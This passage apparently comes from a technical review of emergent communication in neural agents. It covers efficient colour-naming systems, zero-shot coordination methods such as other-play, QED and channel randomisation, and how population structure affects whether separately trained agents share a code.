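| {red, orange}, {green, blue} | 1 | 1 |
| {red, green}, {orange, blue} | 1 | 0.53 |
| {red}, {orange}, {green, blue} | 1.5 | 1.27 |
| {red, orange}, {green}, {blue} | 1.5 | 1.27 |
| each colour separate | 2 | 1.53 |

A word can't carry more information about the colour than about the speaker's meaning, so informativeness never exceeds complexity. The code that separates warm from cool reaches this limit and lies on the frontier. The code that groups red with green is just as complex but only about half as informative, because the speaker's uncertainty blurs the distinction it makes. With $\beta$ = 1.5, the warm–cool code gives the lowest value in the table, −0.5. With $\beta$ = 2, informativeness is weighted heavily enough that four separate words do best, at −1.06.

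### Neural networks near the frontier

*Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2021) used this account to compare neural agents with 108 languages from the survey and with English. In the game, the receiver gets one word and chooses between the target and another chip. The vocabulary has 1,024 words, more than enough to name every chip separately. Chaabouni and colleagues tried seven settings for how different the two chips had to be, and ran each from 20 random starts. They analysed the 60 runs in which agents reached at least 95 percent success.

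All 60 systems lay close to the frontier, and their inefficiency fell within the human range. Their complexity ran from 0.84 to 2.8 bits, although naming every chip separately would take about 8.4 bits. Greater complexity could still have improved success in the game. In the hardest setting, the best pair reached 95.5 percent success with 2.5 bits, whereas artificial speakers built with a clustering algorithm needed 5.4 bits to reach 100 percent.

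To find out what kept the systems simple, Chaabouni and colleagues varied how discrete the messages were during training. Less discrete messages led to more complex naming systems, and the least discrete ones also made the systems less efficient. They conclude that discrete communication itself keeps naming systems simple and efficient, with no need for a limit specific to human biology.

Their main analysis measures each run's efficiency, not how closely its boundaries match those of other runs. They also compared the agents' partitions with human ones and found partial differences and some shared features, such as categories that form compact regions. None of this shows that two of the 60 pairs would divide the chips the same way.

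### Efficient systems can still differ

Two systems can be close to the same frontier without being close to each other. In the four-colour example, the two three-word codes have the same complexity and informativeness, and both fall only about 0.04 bits short of the frontier. The frontier is about 1.30 bits at this complexity because it also allows speakers to vary their words at random. But one code separates red from orange and the other separates green from blue, and their adjusted Rand index is −0.2, below the level expected by chance.

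In the same way, many different partitions of the 330 chips can share a position near the frontier. Carlsson and colleagues tested how common this is by generating colour systems without training any agents. They picked random chips as the prototypes of 3 to 10 categories and gave word $w$ for chip $c$ a probability proportional to

$$e^{-\eta\,\lVert x_c - x_w \rVert^2},$$

where $x_c$ and $x_w$ are the positions of the chip and the prototype in CIELAB and $\eta$ controls how sharp the boundaries are. They made 100 systems for each number of categories and kept their complexity within the human range.

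All 800 systems were close to the frontier, and they tended to be more efficient than the human ones. But 38 percent of them were unlike every language in the survey. That percentage depends on the cut-off, which Carlsson and colleagues took from three illustrative examples, but such systems exist whatever the cut-off, so efficiency does not imply resemblance. If a random system can be as efficient as a human one without resembling any human system, two trained pairs can be equally efficient without resembling each other.

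*Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity* (Tucker, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which many codes are equally informative. A passenger has two words for telling an inattentive driver the angle of the steering wheel. The most informative codes divide the circle of angles in half, and any line through the centre is equally good. These codes range from somewhat helpful to useless for going straight. If going straight is the only goal, the best code has one word for "straight" and another for "veering". A specific task can therefore determine category boundaries that informativeness alone does not.

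### Passing a system to new learners

Carlsson and colleagues then asked whether a process resembling cultural evolution would favour human-like systems over other efficient ones. In their simulation, each generation consists of a new speaker and a new listener with random starting weights. It proceeds in three steps:

1. The new speaker learns from 300 pairs of colours and words that the previous speaker produced. The listener then learns to understand the new speaker.
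2. The two agents play a colour game with the same reward as Kågebäck and colleagues used, and both adjust.
3. The speaker names a fresh sample of colours, which the next generation will learn from.

The first generation learns from random names, and a run lasts up to 250 generations. Carlsson and colleagues ran the simulation 100 times for each vocabulary size from 3 to 10 and another 100 times with 100 words available.

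The resulting systems were about as efficient as the random ones and more similar to human languages. Even with 100 words available, the agents' systems stayed within the human range of complexity. Carlsson and colleagues also started the simulation from the 302 random systems that were unlike any human language. The average distance to the closest human language fell from 0.38 to 0.25. Efficiency improved only slightly, so the systems mostly moved towards human-like boundaries rather than towards the frontier.

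Both learning and communication contributed to this result. Without communication, the systems became too simple, and about 6 percent ended up with a single category for all colours. The systems became more complex than human languages when there were no new generations.

To see whether separate runs agreed, Carlsson and colleagues grouped similar systems into clusters. The three-word systems formed a larger cluster that resembled human languages and a smaller one that resembled the system on the frontier. Of the four-word systems, 93 percent fell into clusters that resembled both human and optimal systems. The other 7 percent separated green from blue but had no clear word for dark colours, a combination not found in the survey. All the clusters of five- and six-word systems corresponded fairly well to human systems.

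The runs thus seem to favour a few partitions, but the clustering method could exaggerate this. Carlsson and colleagues considered only two, three or four clusters, so they could not have found just one, or more than four. They show one representative system from each cluster and do not report how much the systems within a cluster differ. An average distance between runs, like the one Kågebäck and colleagues calculated, would be stronger evidence.

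Rewarding efficiency directly can also produce human-like systems. *Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2022) trains agents on an objective with separate terms for utility (success at the task), informativeness and complexity. Carlsson and colleagues report that agents trained with this kind of objective in 2022 developed colour systems that were almost optimal and similar to human ones. Tucker and colleagues later developed the approach across three domains and found that limiting complexity brought the agents closer to human languages. These studies compare agents with people, so they do not establish how similar one run is to another. The efficiency is also less surprising than in the other studies, because the training objective rewards it.

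### Where the agreement comes from

If agents from two runs divide colours similarly, the cause could be their perception, the colours they need to discuss, the limits of the channel or the way they learn. The next table separates these possibilities by what the experimenters changed.

| What changed | Study | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to tell similar hues apart | Baronchelli and colleagues | separate populations | human discrimination lowered dispersion by about 12% |
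| How often each hue appears | Baronchelli and colleagues | separate populations | the effect of human discrimination persisted |
| Noise in the colours seen | Kågebäck and colleagues | separate pairs | fewer words, but little clear effect on agreement for a given number of words |
| How fine the distinctions must be | Chaabouni and colleagues | efficiency | finer distinctions made systems more complex but no less efficient |
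| How discrete the messages are | Chaabouni and colleagues | efficiency | smoother messages made systems more complex and eventually less efficient |
| Transmission to new learners | Carlsson and colleagues | efficiency and human similarity | balanced simplicity against informativeness |

A limited channel can explain why every pair merges colours, but not why two pairs would merge the same ones. If all hues were interchangeable, many partitions would work equally well, as they did with the four objects. The colour chips may favour some partitions because they form an irregular solid in CIELAB, and some ways of dividing it keep similar colours together better than others.

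Perception is therefore a strong candidate for why neural pairs agree. Gong, Gao and colleagues (2019) reach a similar conclusion with another agent model in *Perceptual constraints on colours induce the universality of linguistic colour categorisation*, where colour stimuli that reflect human perception were enough to produce categories like those in the survey. But Kågebäck, Chaabouni and Carlsson all gave their neural agents CIELAB coordinates, so their studies can't show how much agreement would remain if each pair saw colours differently, or if the agents' colour space had nothing to do with human vision.

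Frequency of need is harder to assess. Kågebäck and colleagues made all chips equally common. Chaabouni and colleagues did the same in their main experiments and found similar efficiency when some colours were more common than others. Carlsson and colleagues instead used frequencies from Zaslavsky and colleagues' work. *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* estimates such frequencies for each language from how its speakers name colours. If Carlsson and colleagues' frequencies were estimated the same way, their agents had some information about human categories before the first game.

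A bias in learning could also produce agreement. In *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026) treat ease of learning and efficient communication as two possible explanations for what languages have in common. In earlier work, they found that neural networks learn convex colour categories more easily than others. A category is convex if every colour between two of its members also belongs to it.

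Carlsson and colleagues tested whether this is enough to account for human categories. They designed colour systems to be unlike human ones by dividing the chip grid into vertical stripes, so that hue alone determined the category and a pale pink shared a word with a dark red. These systems were highly convex, and a network learned them as easily as it learned human ones, but they were not especially efficient. Moving every stripe a few columns to the side would give another convex system with different boundaries.

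Most of the universals that Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik try to explain take the form "all words of kind K have meanings with property P", partly because it is difficult to establish that words in two languages have exactly the same meaning. Two languages can satisfy every universal of this form and still have different boundaries for green.

Recent experiments address other questions about colour words. In *NeLLCom-Lex* (2025), the agents first learn an existing human colour vocabulary, and *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context* (2026) builds on that framework. Any agreement between such agents could come from the human vocabulary they learned first. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) train whole populations from scratch, partly on 47,000 scenes of three colours each.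 They measure how often two members of a population use the same symbol for the same scene, which compares labels rather than category boundaries.

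## Training agents to be understood by strangers

Agents from separate runs can draw similar colour boundaries and still not understand each other's words. When signals are interchangeable, each ordinary training run settles by chance on one of many equally good codes. To get around this, researchers have made some signals better suited to some meanings, trained agents to avoid arbitrary choices, let agents set up a code at the start of each game, and placed messages in a space where distance has a meaning. All of these methods require the agents to have something in common before they meet. It matters who supplies it, because strangers will also understand each other if a designer has in effect given them the same code.

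### Cheap messages for common meanings

Suppose a sender has three intents, or things it may need to convey, with frequencies 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It has three messages, which take 1, 2 and 3 units of energy to send. Six codes give each intent its own message.

| Energy for the intent with frequency 0.5 | Energy for 0.3 | Energy for 0.2 | Expected energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.8 |
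| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.3 |

The first row, for example, comes to 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.7. To see why this order always wins, take two intents with frequencies $p > q$ and two messages with costs $c < d$. Giving the commoner intent the dearer message wastes

$$(pd + qc) - (pc + qd) = (p - q)(d - c),$$

which is always positive. Swapping two messages therefore improves every code except the first. Two designers who know the frequencies and costs can work out the same code without consulting each other.

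The penalty for using energy can also determine how the best code groups intents into messages. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and the pair loses 0.3 points for each unit of energy it uses. The best code with three messages then averages 1 − 0.3 × 1.7 = 0.49 points. If the rarest intent shared the lowest-energy message with the most common one, the receiver would be right 80 percent of the time and the pair would use 1.3 units, for an average of 0.41 points. At a penalty of 0.6 points per unit, three messages average −0.02 points and the shared message averages 0.02, so the best code has two categories instead of three.

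Ties in message cost make the choice of protocol ambiguous again. If the messages cost 1, 2 and 2, the two rarer intents can be assigned to the two costlier messages in either order. Two pairs that choose at random agree completely half the time and otherwise agree only on the most common intent, so strangers succeed 75 percent of the time on average. If all three messages cost the same, strangers succeed a third of the time. A receiver that ignored the messages and always named the most common intent would be right half the time.

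### Symbols and robot arms

Bullard, Meier and colleagues tested this idea in *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations*. They gave agents five intents with frequencies of about 0.44, 0.22, 0.14, 0.11 and 0.09. In one task, each of ten symbols required a different amount of energy. In another, there were 17 symbols but only five different amounts, so many symbols required the same energy. The table gives the cross-play scores.

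| Symbols | No energy cost in training | Energy cost in training | Always naming the commonest intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, all with different costs | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| 17, many with equal costs | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.44 |

The energy cost helped in both tasks, but with ties, strangers would still have scored higher by ignoring the messages. Even without ties, they scored well below the 0.97 that agents reached with their training partners, and results varied widely between pairings. The formula above suggests one reason. Swapping the messages for the two rarest intents wastes only 0.11 − 0.09 = 0.02 units of energy for each unit of energy by which the messages differ, compared with 0.22 for the two most common intents. Training therefore does little to correct a wrong order among rare intents, although a stranger who expects the right order will misread them.

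In the main experiment, the senders were simulated robot arms with four joints, and each message was a five-step movement. Movements that needed more torque used more energy. Receivers from other runs could not immediately understand these movements. Bullard, Meier and colleagues therefore trained a new observer on 80 percent of the senders and tested it on the rest. The observer saw either the whole movement or a single number, the energy it took. In some runs, the senders first practised using little energy for every intent.

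| Intents | Always naming the commonest | Observer sees movement | Observer sees energy | Movement, after practice | Energy, after practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.995 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The senders moved differently but had converged considerably on how much energy to use for each intent. The experimenters generally had to tell the observer that energy was what mattered. The clearest exception is the task with ten intents after practice, where seeing the movement was enough for the observer to beat the baseline. The paper's introduction attributes the 0.61 with ten intents to the practice phase, but the results list that figure for senders without practice.

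The agents in these experiments worked out much of the code themselves, but the designers supplied a common ranking of intents by frequency and of messages by effort. They usually also pointed the observer to the relevant feature.

### Other-play

Hu, Lerer and colleagues proposed *other-play* in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. The method prepares an agent for partners that have made different arbitrary choices:

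1. The designer lists the relabellings that are symmetries of the game.
2. At the start of each training episode, the program draws a random relabelling from the list for each agent.
3. Each agent sees and acts in its own relabelled version of the game, while the game itself proceeds as usual.
4. The agents learn from their shared reward, and the next episode begins with a new draw.

The objective is

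$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\; J\big(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the list of symmetries, $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two agents' rules, and $J$ is their average reward.

In the example with costs 1, 2 and 2, the only relabelling that changes anything swaps the two messages that cost 2. A code with a separate message for each intent is always right without the swap and right half the time with it, so it averages 75 percent. Agents can do better by using the message that costs 1 for both the most common and the rarest intents, and either of the other messages for the remaining intent. The receiver is then right 80 percent of the time, with or without the swap. Agents trained by ordinary self-play would not settle on this code if energy use mattered little, because a code with a separate message for each intent is always right with a fixed partner. Preparing for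 strangers can therefore change how agents group intents as well as which signals they use.

If all N signals are interchangeable and carry no penalty, random relabelling turns whichever signal the sender chooses into each of the N signals equally often. The receiver learns nothing from the signal, so it can do no better than always guess the most common state. If three states occur with frequencies of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, this guess is right half the time, compared with a third of the time for strangers trained by ordinary self-play. Other-play teaches agents to ignore signals that a stranger would misread, but it can't give those signals a meaning.

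Other-play is more useful when messages already carry some information. In the card game Hanabi, players see their partner's cards but not their own, and they work together to build five coloured stacks in order, for up to 25 points. A player can use a hint to point out, for example, all the partner's blue cards. The colours are interchangeable, but the hint is always true. Hu and colleagues compared four training methods. The extra task in the table was to predict whether a card was playable, discardable or not known to be either.

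| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The extra task alone helped at least as much as other-play. Hu and colleagues attribute its effect to agents basing their actions on what they could infer about the cards. Combining both methods also worked better with people than self-play did. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with an agent trained on the combination and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

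Some private conventions remain after relabelling. One agent trained with other-play used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". Swapping the colours does not change this rule, so other-play does not discourage it. A stranger who has not learned the rule will still misunderstand the hint.

### Finding the symmetries by comparing runs

Hu and colleagues gave their agents the list of symmetries. Finding all the symmetries of a game is computationally hard in general, but Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication*, found a way to avoid searching the rules of the game. Since separate runs tend to learn different symmetric versions of the best code, their algorithm, QED, finds the symmetries by comparing runs:

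1. Train several pairs by ordinary self-play and keep only the best.
2. For every two pairs, search for the relabelling that makes one pair's rules most like the other's, and keep it if the match is close enough.
3. Train new pairs with other-play, using all the relabellings found so far.
4. Repeat until strangers do about as well as training partners.

Bullard and colleagues returned to the tasks with 10 and 17 symbols. In the 17-symbol task, one symbol had the lowest cost, and the other 16 formed four groups of four, with equal costs within each group. If the agents treat the symbols in a group as synonyms, they can give each of five intents its own cost level.

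| Training method | Strangers, 10 symbols | Partners, 17 symbols | Strangers, 17 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| Self-play, keeping only the best runs | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| Other-play, symmetries supplied | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| QED | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

There is one best code with ten symbols, so discarding the weaker runs was enough. With 17 symbols, however, even excellent pairs chose different symbols from the same group. QED matched other-play without being given the symmetries. It also found which symbols a stranger should treat as the same message and which it should keep apart.

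Bullard and colleagues then removed the differences in cost, frequency, or both. The scores are for strangers trained with QED in the 17-symbol task.

| | Intents equally common | Intents with different frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Free messages | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Costly messages | 0.20 | 0.93 |

Neither costs nor frequencies alone determine which message should go with which intent, because costs rank only the messages and frequencies rank only the intents. The score of 0.27 probably does not indicate any communication, even though it is slightly above the 0.20 expected from random guessing among five intents. The score is the probability that the receiver gives to the right intent. A receiver that learned nothing from the messages and matched its probabilities to the frequencies would score 0.44² + 0.22² + 0.14² + 0.11² + 0.09² ≈ 0.28.

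The method depends heavily on good training runs. Suppose one run in the three-intent example finds the code with an expected cost of 1.7, and another gets stuck at 1.8 with a code that differs only in swapping the messages that cost 2 and 3. An algorithm that compared the two codes could treat these messages as interchangeable. Other-play would then train the agents to ignore a difference they should have used. Bullard and colleagues warn that suboptimal runs can lead QED to wrong symmetries in this way, and they used trial and error to choose how many runs to discard.

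The pairs in the final round also have more in common than independently trained pairs usually do. In the published algorithm, they all train with the same list of relabellings, made by comparing earlier pairs. Two designers who each ran QED from the beginning would have separate lists. This would make no difference if both lists were complete, but a mistake in one could leave their agents incompatible. A demanding test would pair agents from separate runs of the whole algorithm.

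### Later methods

Other researchers have tried to train agents without a list of symmetries. In *k-level reasoning*, a level-1 agent learns the best response to a partner that acts at random, a level-2 agent learns the best response to level 1, and so on. When Hu and colleagues tried this in Hanabi, agents at the first three levels scored between 0.95 and 1.49 points with strangers. Cui, Hu and colleagues obtained competitive results by training all the levels at the same time (*K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, 2022).

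This success depends on hints that are true from the start. If signals have no prior meaning, a random sender's signals contain no information, so the level-1 receiver ignores them. A random receiver also ignores signals, so the level-1 sender has no reason to prefer any signal. Bullard and colleagues conclude that agents that reason this way can never learn to signal in their game.

Wolski and colleagues, who tested other-play across different versions of a program in 2026, also cite *Equivariant networks for zero-shot coordination* and *Expected Return Symmetries*. An equivariant network responds to relabelled inputs with outputs relabelled in the same way, so its design rules out some arbitrary choices. *Expected Return Symmetries* extends the search to relabellings that preserve the expected score, even if they don't preserve every rule of the game. But in a game with free, interchangeable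 signals, a better search would only confirm that the signals are interchangeable, and the agents would still need some other way to connect a signal to a state.

### Setting up a code on the spot

Agents that meet without a shared code can create one if they can point to things together. Cope and Schoots (2024) built a small game around this idea in *Channel Randomisation Methods for Zero-Shot Communication*. In the first three rounds, a teacher and a student see the same item, and the teacher sends one of five symbols. The teacher then sees an item hidden from the student and sends a symbol, and the student must name the item.

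When Cope and Schoots trained agents normally, each pair ignored the lesson and memorised a fixed code. Partners played perfectly together, but strangers were right only 39 percent of the time, close to the one in three expected from guessing. To make memorising useless, the researchers changed the messages before they reached the student.

With *channel permutation*, the program shuffles the five symbols at the start of each game and keeps that shuffle throughout. The items below stand in for the binary numbers in the experiment.

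| Round | Teacher sees | Student sees | Teacher sends | Student receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | apple | apple | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | boot | boot | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | candle | candle | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | boot | nothing | 2 | 1 |

The student can answer "boot" because it received symbol 1 when both agents saw the boot. In the next game, symbol 1 may accompany a different item, so the student has to learn the code again. Cope and Schoots noted in the earlier version of this work, *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, that shuffling all the symbols is a form of other-play. Here the agents can still communicate under other-play, because the student can recognise a repeated symbol whatever its label.

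During the lesson, *message mutation* replaces individual symbols from the teacher, with a fixed probability, by symbols that have not yet appeared in the game. The teacher sees the replacement and must use it if the same item comes up later. This method needs a three-part training objective that rewards the student for answering in line with the lesson, and the teacher for keeping to the code in the lesson and for using a different symbol for each item.

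Cope and Schoots also tested each role separately by giving the agents a lesson with a random code. In the table, responsiveness is 1 if an agent follows the code perfectly and near 0 if it ignores the code. Diversity is 1 if the teacher uses a different symbol for each item.

| Training | Teacher's responsiveness | Student's responsiveness | Diversity of symbols | Success with strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
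| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.39 |
| Permutation of all five symbols | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.96 |
| Mutation, probability 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Mutation, probability 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.49 |

Both methods let strangers understand each other almost perfectly. But when the program replaced every symbol, teachers never learned to produce a clear code themselves, because the replacements always provided one. Permutation avoided this problem but took longer to train.

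The agents share a procedure for setting up a code but need not share the code. With permutation, for example, the teacher can always use the same private symbols, because the shuffle affects the lesson and the final message in the same way. The teacher's responsiveness of 0 means it doesn't adopt a code someone else has introduced. Two teachers could therefore use different symbols for every item and both be understood by the same student. Comparing their codes would show no agreement on signals, even though cross-play was nearly perfect.

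The experiment also provides little evidence on whether agents would form the same categories. The designers chose the three items, showed them one at a time and trained the students to name them. They also gave both agents the same view during the lesson, and both learned in training that the lesson comes before the test. The strangers do not adjust their weights when they meet, but they use their memory to adapt during the lesson. This makes the task easier than communicating with a stranger from the first message.

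It is uncertain how well the procedure would extend to larger games. With five symbols and three items, there are only 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 possible codes, so a student could have met every code many times in training. Cope and Schoots argue, but did not test, that memorising every code becomes impractical as the numbers of items and symbols grow, which would force agents to learn the general skill.

In a side result, Cope and Schoots found that a small difference in architecture led agents to categorise the same situations differently. When they used the special objective without changing any messages, some teachers used symbols for the items, while others used them for the order of the rounds. A teacher of the second kind might always send symbol 4 first, whatever the item. Which kind developed depended on whether the network's first layer had a standard nonlinear step called a ReLU. With randomised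 messages, the agents consistently used symbols for the items.

### Messages in a continuous space

The symbols in these games are usually all equally different from one another, so knowing what eight of ten symbols mean doesn't help identify the other two, except by ruling out the meanings already taken. In *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces*, Tucker, Li and colleagues (2021) instead represented each symbol, or token, as a point in a continuous space. The agents still chose from a fixed set of tokens, but training could move tokens with similar meanings closer together.

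In one game, a listener had to travel to one of nine landmarks, arranged in three clusters. The messages passed through a noisy channel, and the penalty for going to the wrong landmark was smaller if it was near the right one. The tokens for nearby landmarks moved closer together, so noise was more likely to cause a small mistake than a large one. In another game, Tucker and colleagues sent a listener the midpoint between two tokens, and the listener often went to the midpoint between the two corresponding places.

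"Zero-shot" in this work refers mainly to new messages and new kinds of object. Tucker and colleagues trained teams on photographs from eight classes of animals and vehicles, then tested them on one unseen class of each. They fixed the tokens in advance as a language model's vectors for the class names, and used 100 labelled examples to teach the agents which token went with which image. Given the vector for an unfamiliar class name, the listener chose the right photograph 58 percent of the time. Given captions written by people, it did so 56 percent of the time. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

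These listeners understood some messages they had never received before, but only weakly, and the designers had supplied the shared meanings. Two separate teams given the same word vectors and similar labelled examples might well understand each other, but their agreement would reflect the vocabulary they were given more than any convergence in how they learned to communicate.

In a second test, Tucker and colleagues trained five teams on all ten classes without telling them where to place the tokens. They then showed people a map of one team's tokens, with English labels on eight of them, and asked which of two photographs, an animal or a vehicle, matched one of the unlabelled tokens. Accuracy was 70 percent with this map and 66 percent with one made from the language model's vectors, a difference that could be due to chance.

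People could therefore use part of a dictionary to work out some of the rest. This suggests that the agents' tokens followed at least one distinction that people also make, between animals and vehicles. But the game's reward encouraged that grouping. Mistaking one animal for another, or one vehicle for another, still earned 0.75 points, while confusing an animal with a vehicle earned nothing. Tucker and colleagues confirmed that both this reward and the noise in the channel helped the agents interpret new messages.

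*Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* (2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect the task to matter. It proves, under mild assumptions, that agents can play a referential game optimally with messages that do not group similar objects together. If the receiver must instead reconstruct the object, optimal messages must be consistent in meaning, and the objective also favours codes in which the distance between messages is informative.

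Tucker and colleagues never tested a pair of agents that had trained separately. Even if two such agents arranged their tokens in the same shape, one arrangement could be rotated relative to the other. The agents would therefore need a few shared tokens as anchors, as networks that use relative representations do.

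## Whether larger populations reach the same protocol

Most of the agents described so far trained with only one partner. In a population, agents change partners during training, so they are less likely to develop conventions that only one partner understands. Researchers have therefore asked whether larger populations develop codes that more agents understand. However, even if all the agents in a population use the same code, a separately trained population can use a different one.

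Toquebiau and colleagues measure agreement inside a population by its conventionality, the probability that two of its agents use the same symbol in the same situation. If $u_w$ of the $N$ agents use symbol $w$, this is

$$C = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_w u_w(u_w - 1).$$

If seven of ten agents use symbol 1 for a scene and the other three use symbol 2, conventionality is (7 × 6 + 3 × 2) ÷ 90 = 0.53. The equivalent measure for two populations is the probability that an agent from one and an agent from the other use the same symbol. If everyone in one population uses symbol 1 and everyone in the other uses symbol 2, conventionality is 1 in both, but agreement between them is 0.

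If the symbols are interchangeable, larger populations cannot improve this second figure. The expected agreement is then 1/V, where V is the number of symbols, as it is for separate pairs. With 100 symbols, that is 1 percent whether the populations have ten agents or a thousand. Size could still affect which scenes share a word, because the symbols being interchangeable does not limit how similarly two populations can group scenes.

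### Partners who succeed without sharing a code

In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues showed that even two regular partners may not share a code. In their game, the sender sees a red or green state and the receiver opens or closes a switch. Both gain a point if the action suits the state and lose one otherwise. The sender never sees the action, the receiver never sees the state, and neither knows which action suits which state. Either agent can take either role.

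Suppose the right response is to open the switch for red and close it for green. Agents P and Q could then learn the following code:

| Sender | Signal for red | Signal for green | Receiver's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 2 | Q opens on 1 and closes on 2 |
| Q | 2 | 1 | P opens on 2 and closes on 1 |

Every round succeeds, even though the two agents use opposite codes and cannot detect the mismatch. If P received the signal it sends for red, it would close the switch.

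Kondylidis and colleagues ran this experiment 1,000 times, with 10,000 rounds in each run. The pairs ended with the maximum reward, but the sender would have acted as the receiver did in only 49 percent of rounds. This is about the rate expected by chance, because each direction has two perfect codes, and if the pair settles each direction independently, the codes will match half the time.

A third agent, R, removes this freedom if all three play one another. R responds to signal 1 in the same way whoever sends it, so P and Q must use it for the same state to succeed with R. The same reasoning applies when P or Q is the receiver. All three agents must therefore use the same code, both to send and to receive. But if P and R never play each other, they can use one code when sending to Q, while Q uses the opposite code when sending to them.

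In their experiments, Kondylidis and colleagues ran 10,000 rounds, then either added a newcomer or let all the existing agents play one another, and ran another 10,000 rounds.

| First population | Sender would have acted as the receiver did | Change | Final reward (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 agents | 49% | a newcomer joins | 0.80 |
| 3 agents, all playing one another | 98% | a newcomer joins | 0.99 |
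| 3 agents, two of them never playing each other | 50% | all play one another | 0.71 |

The average in the first row combines two outcomes. Pairs that already shared a code learned to coordinate with the newcomer, while pairs that used opposite codes did not. A newcomer cannot coordinate with two partners who use the same signal for different states, so at least one partner has to change its code. The learning rule made this difficult because random exploration stopped after 5,000 rounds and agents added up their rewards over the whole experiment, so past rewards strongly influenced their choices. A more flexible learning rule might have allowed these pairs to coordinate with the newcomer.

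Kondylidis and colleagues conclude that shared interpretations require at least three agents and that every agent must be able to play every other. Adding a fourth agent did not help when the population was split into two groups and agents played only with members of the other group. The second condition is stricter than necessary, because the argument about P, Q and R works for any connected population that contains a loop of partners with an odd number of members. Kondylidis and colleagues also note that three agents who all play one another can fix the code for a larger population, because any agent that succeeds with one of them must share their code.

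The argument assumes that there are no spare signals. If P uses 1 for red and Q uses 3, a receiver can learn both signals, and the population succeeds without agreeing on either.

*From Grunts to Grammar* (Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found similar behaviour in neural networks. Two agents on a small grid each see the score of one item, and both must pick up the higher-scoring item at the same time. They can send one of four symbols at each step. Agents trained as a pair succeeded together 98.7 percent of the time, but an agent paired with a copy of itself succeeded only 6.5 percent of the time. When three agents trained together, success with a copy rose to 94.4 percent. Having each agent in a pair also practise with a copy of itself during training had the same effect, as it did in Lovering and Pavlick's experiment.

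Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues also trained 15 agents in a ring, where each agent played only with its two neighbours. When each agent also played with itself, the success of pairs and the similarity of their messages declined gradually with distance around the ring. Without this self-play, an agent's messages could be more like those of an agent it had never met than those of its partner.

The argument about shared receivers suggests why. An agent's two neighbours, which sit two places apart, must send similar messages for it to understand both. Adjacent agents are linked only by a chain of at least seven of these two-place steps around the ring. If each agent tolerates slight differences, these can add up along the chain. Agents in a connected population may therefore succeed with every regular partner but still fail with others.

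### Fixed roles and imitation

Many earlier studies of population size used agents that could only speak or only listen. In *Emergent Communication at Scale* (2022), Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues used a larger dataset, a harder task and up to 100 agents. They found no systematic advantage of larger populations in how well agents handled new inputs or how easily others learned their language, according to Galke, Ram and Raviv's *Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution* (2022).

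In *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication* (2022), Rita, Strub and colleagues argued that population size might matter if the agents were less alike. Galke and colleagues report that larger populations did develop more structured languages when the agents learned at different speeds, but not when only size changed.

In *Revisiting Populations in Multi-Agent Communication*, Michel, Rita and colleagues (2023) divided the population into sender–receiver pairs and limited how much agents adapted to members of other pairs. When only some agents met during training, this reduced the number of different languages in the population and helped agents understand members they had not met. These agents still belonged to the same population, so a code could reach them through intermediaries.

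Toquebiau and colleagues tested what happens when agents take both roles. A speaker sees a set of photographs and names one of them with a single symbol from a vocabulary of 100, and the listener must pick it out. If the listener is wrong, it sees the right answer and learns from it, while the speaker changes nothing. The listener also learns to imitate the speaker by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{imit} = -\log \pi_L(w \mid \text{scene, target}),$$

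where $w$ is the speaker's symbol and $\pi_L$ is the probability that the listener would have chosen it if it had been speaking. In the main experiments, this imitation loss has a weight of 0.2, compared with 1 for the loss from picking the wrong photograph.

The table shows the results for populations of ten agents after two million rounds with CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Each round had ten candidates. The last column gives the number of symbols that made up 95 percent of all messages.

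| Training | Success | Conventionality | Symbols in regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both roles, with imitation | 97.4% | 82.7% | 36 |
| Both roles, without imitation | 98.6% | 68.4% | 77 |
| Fixed roles, without imitation | 88.5% | 13.8% | 62 |

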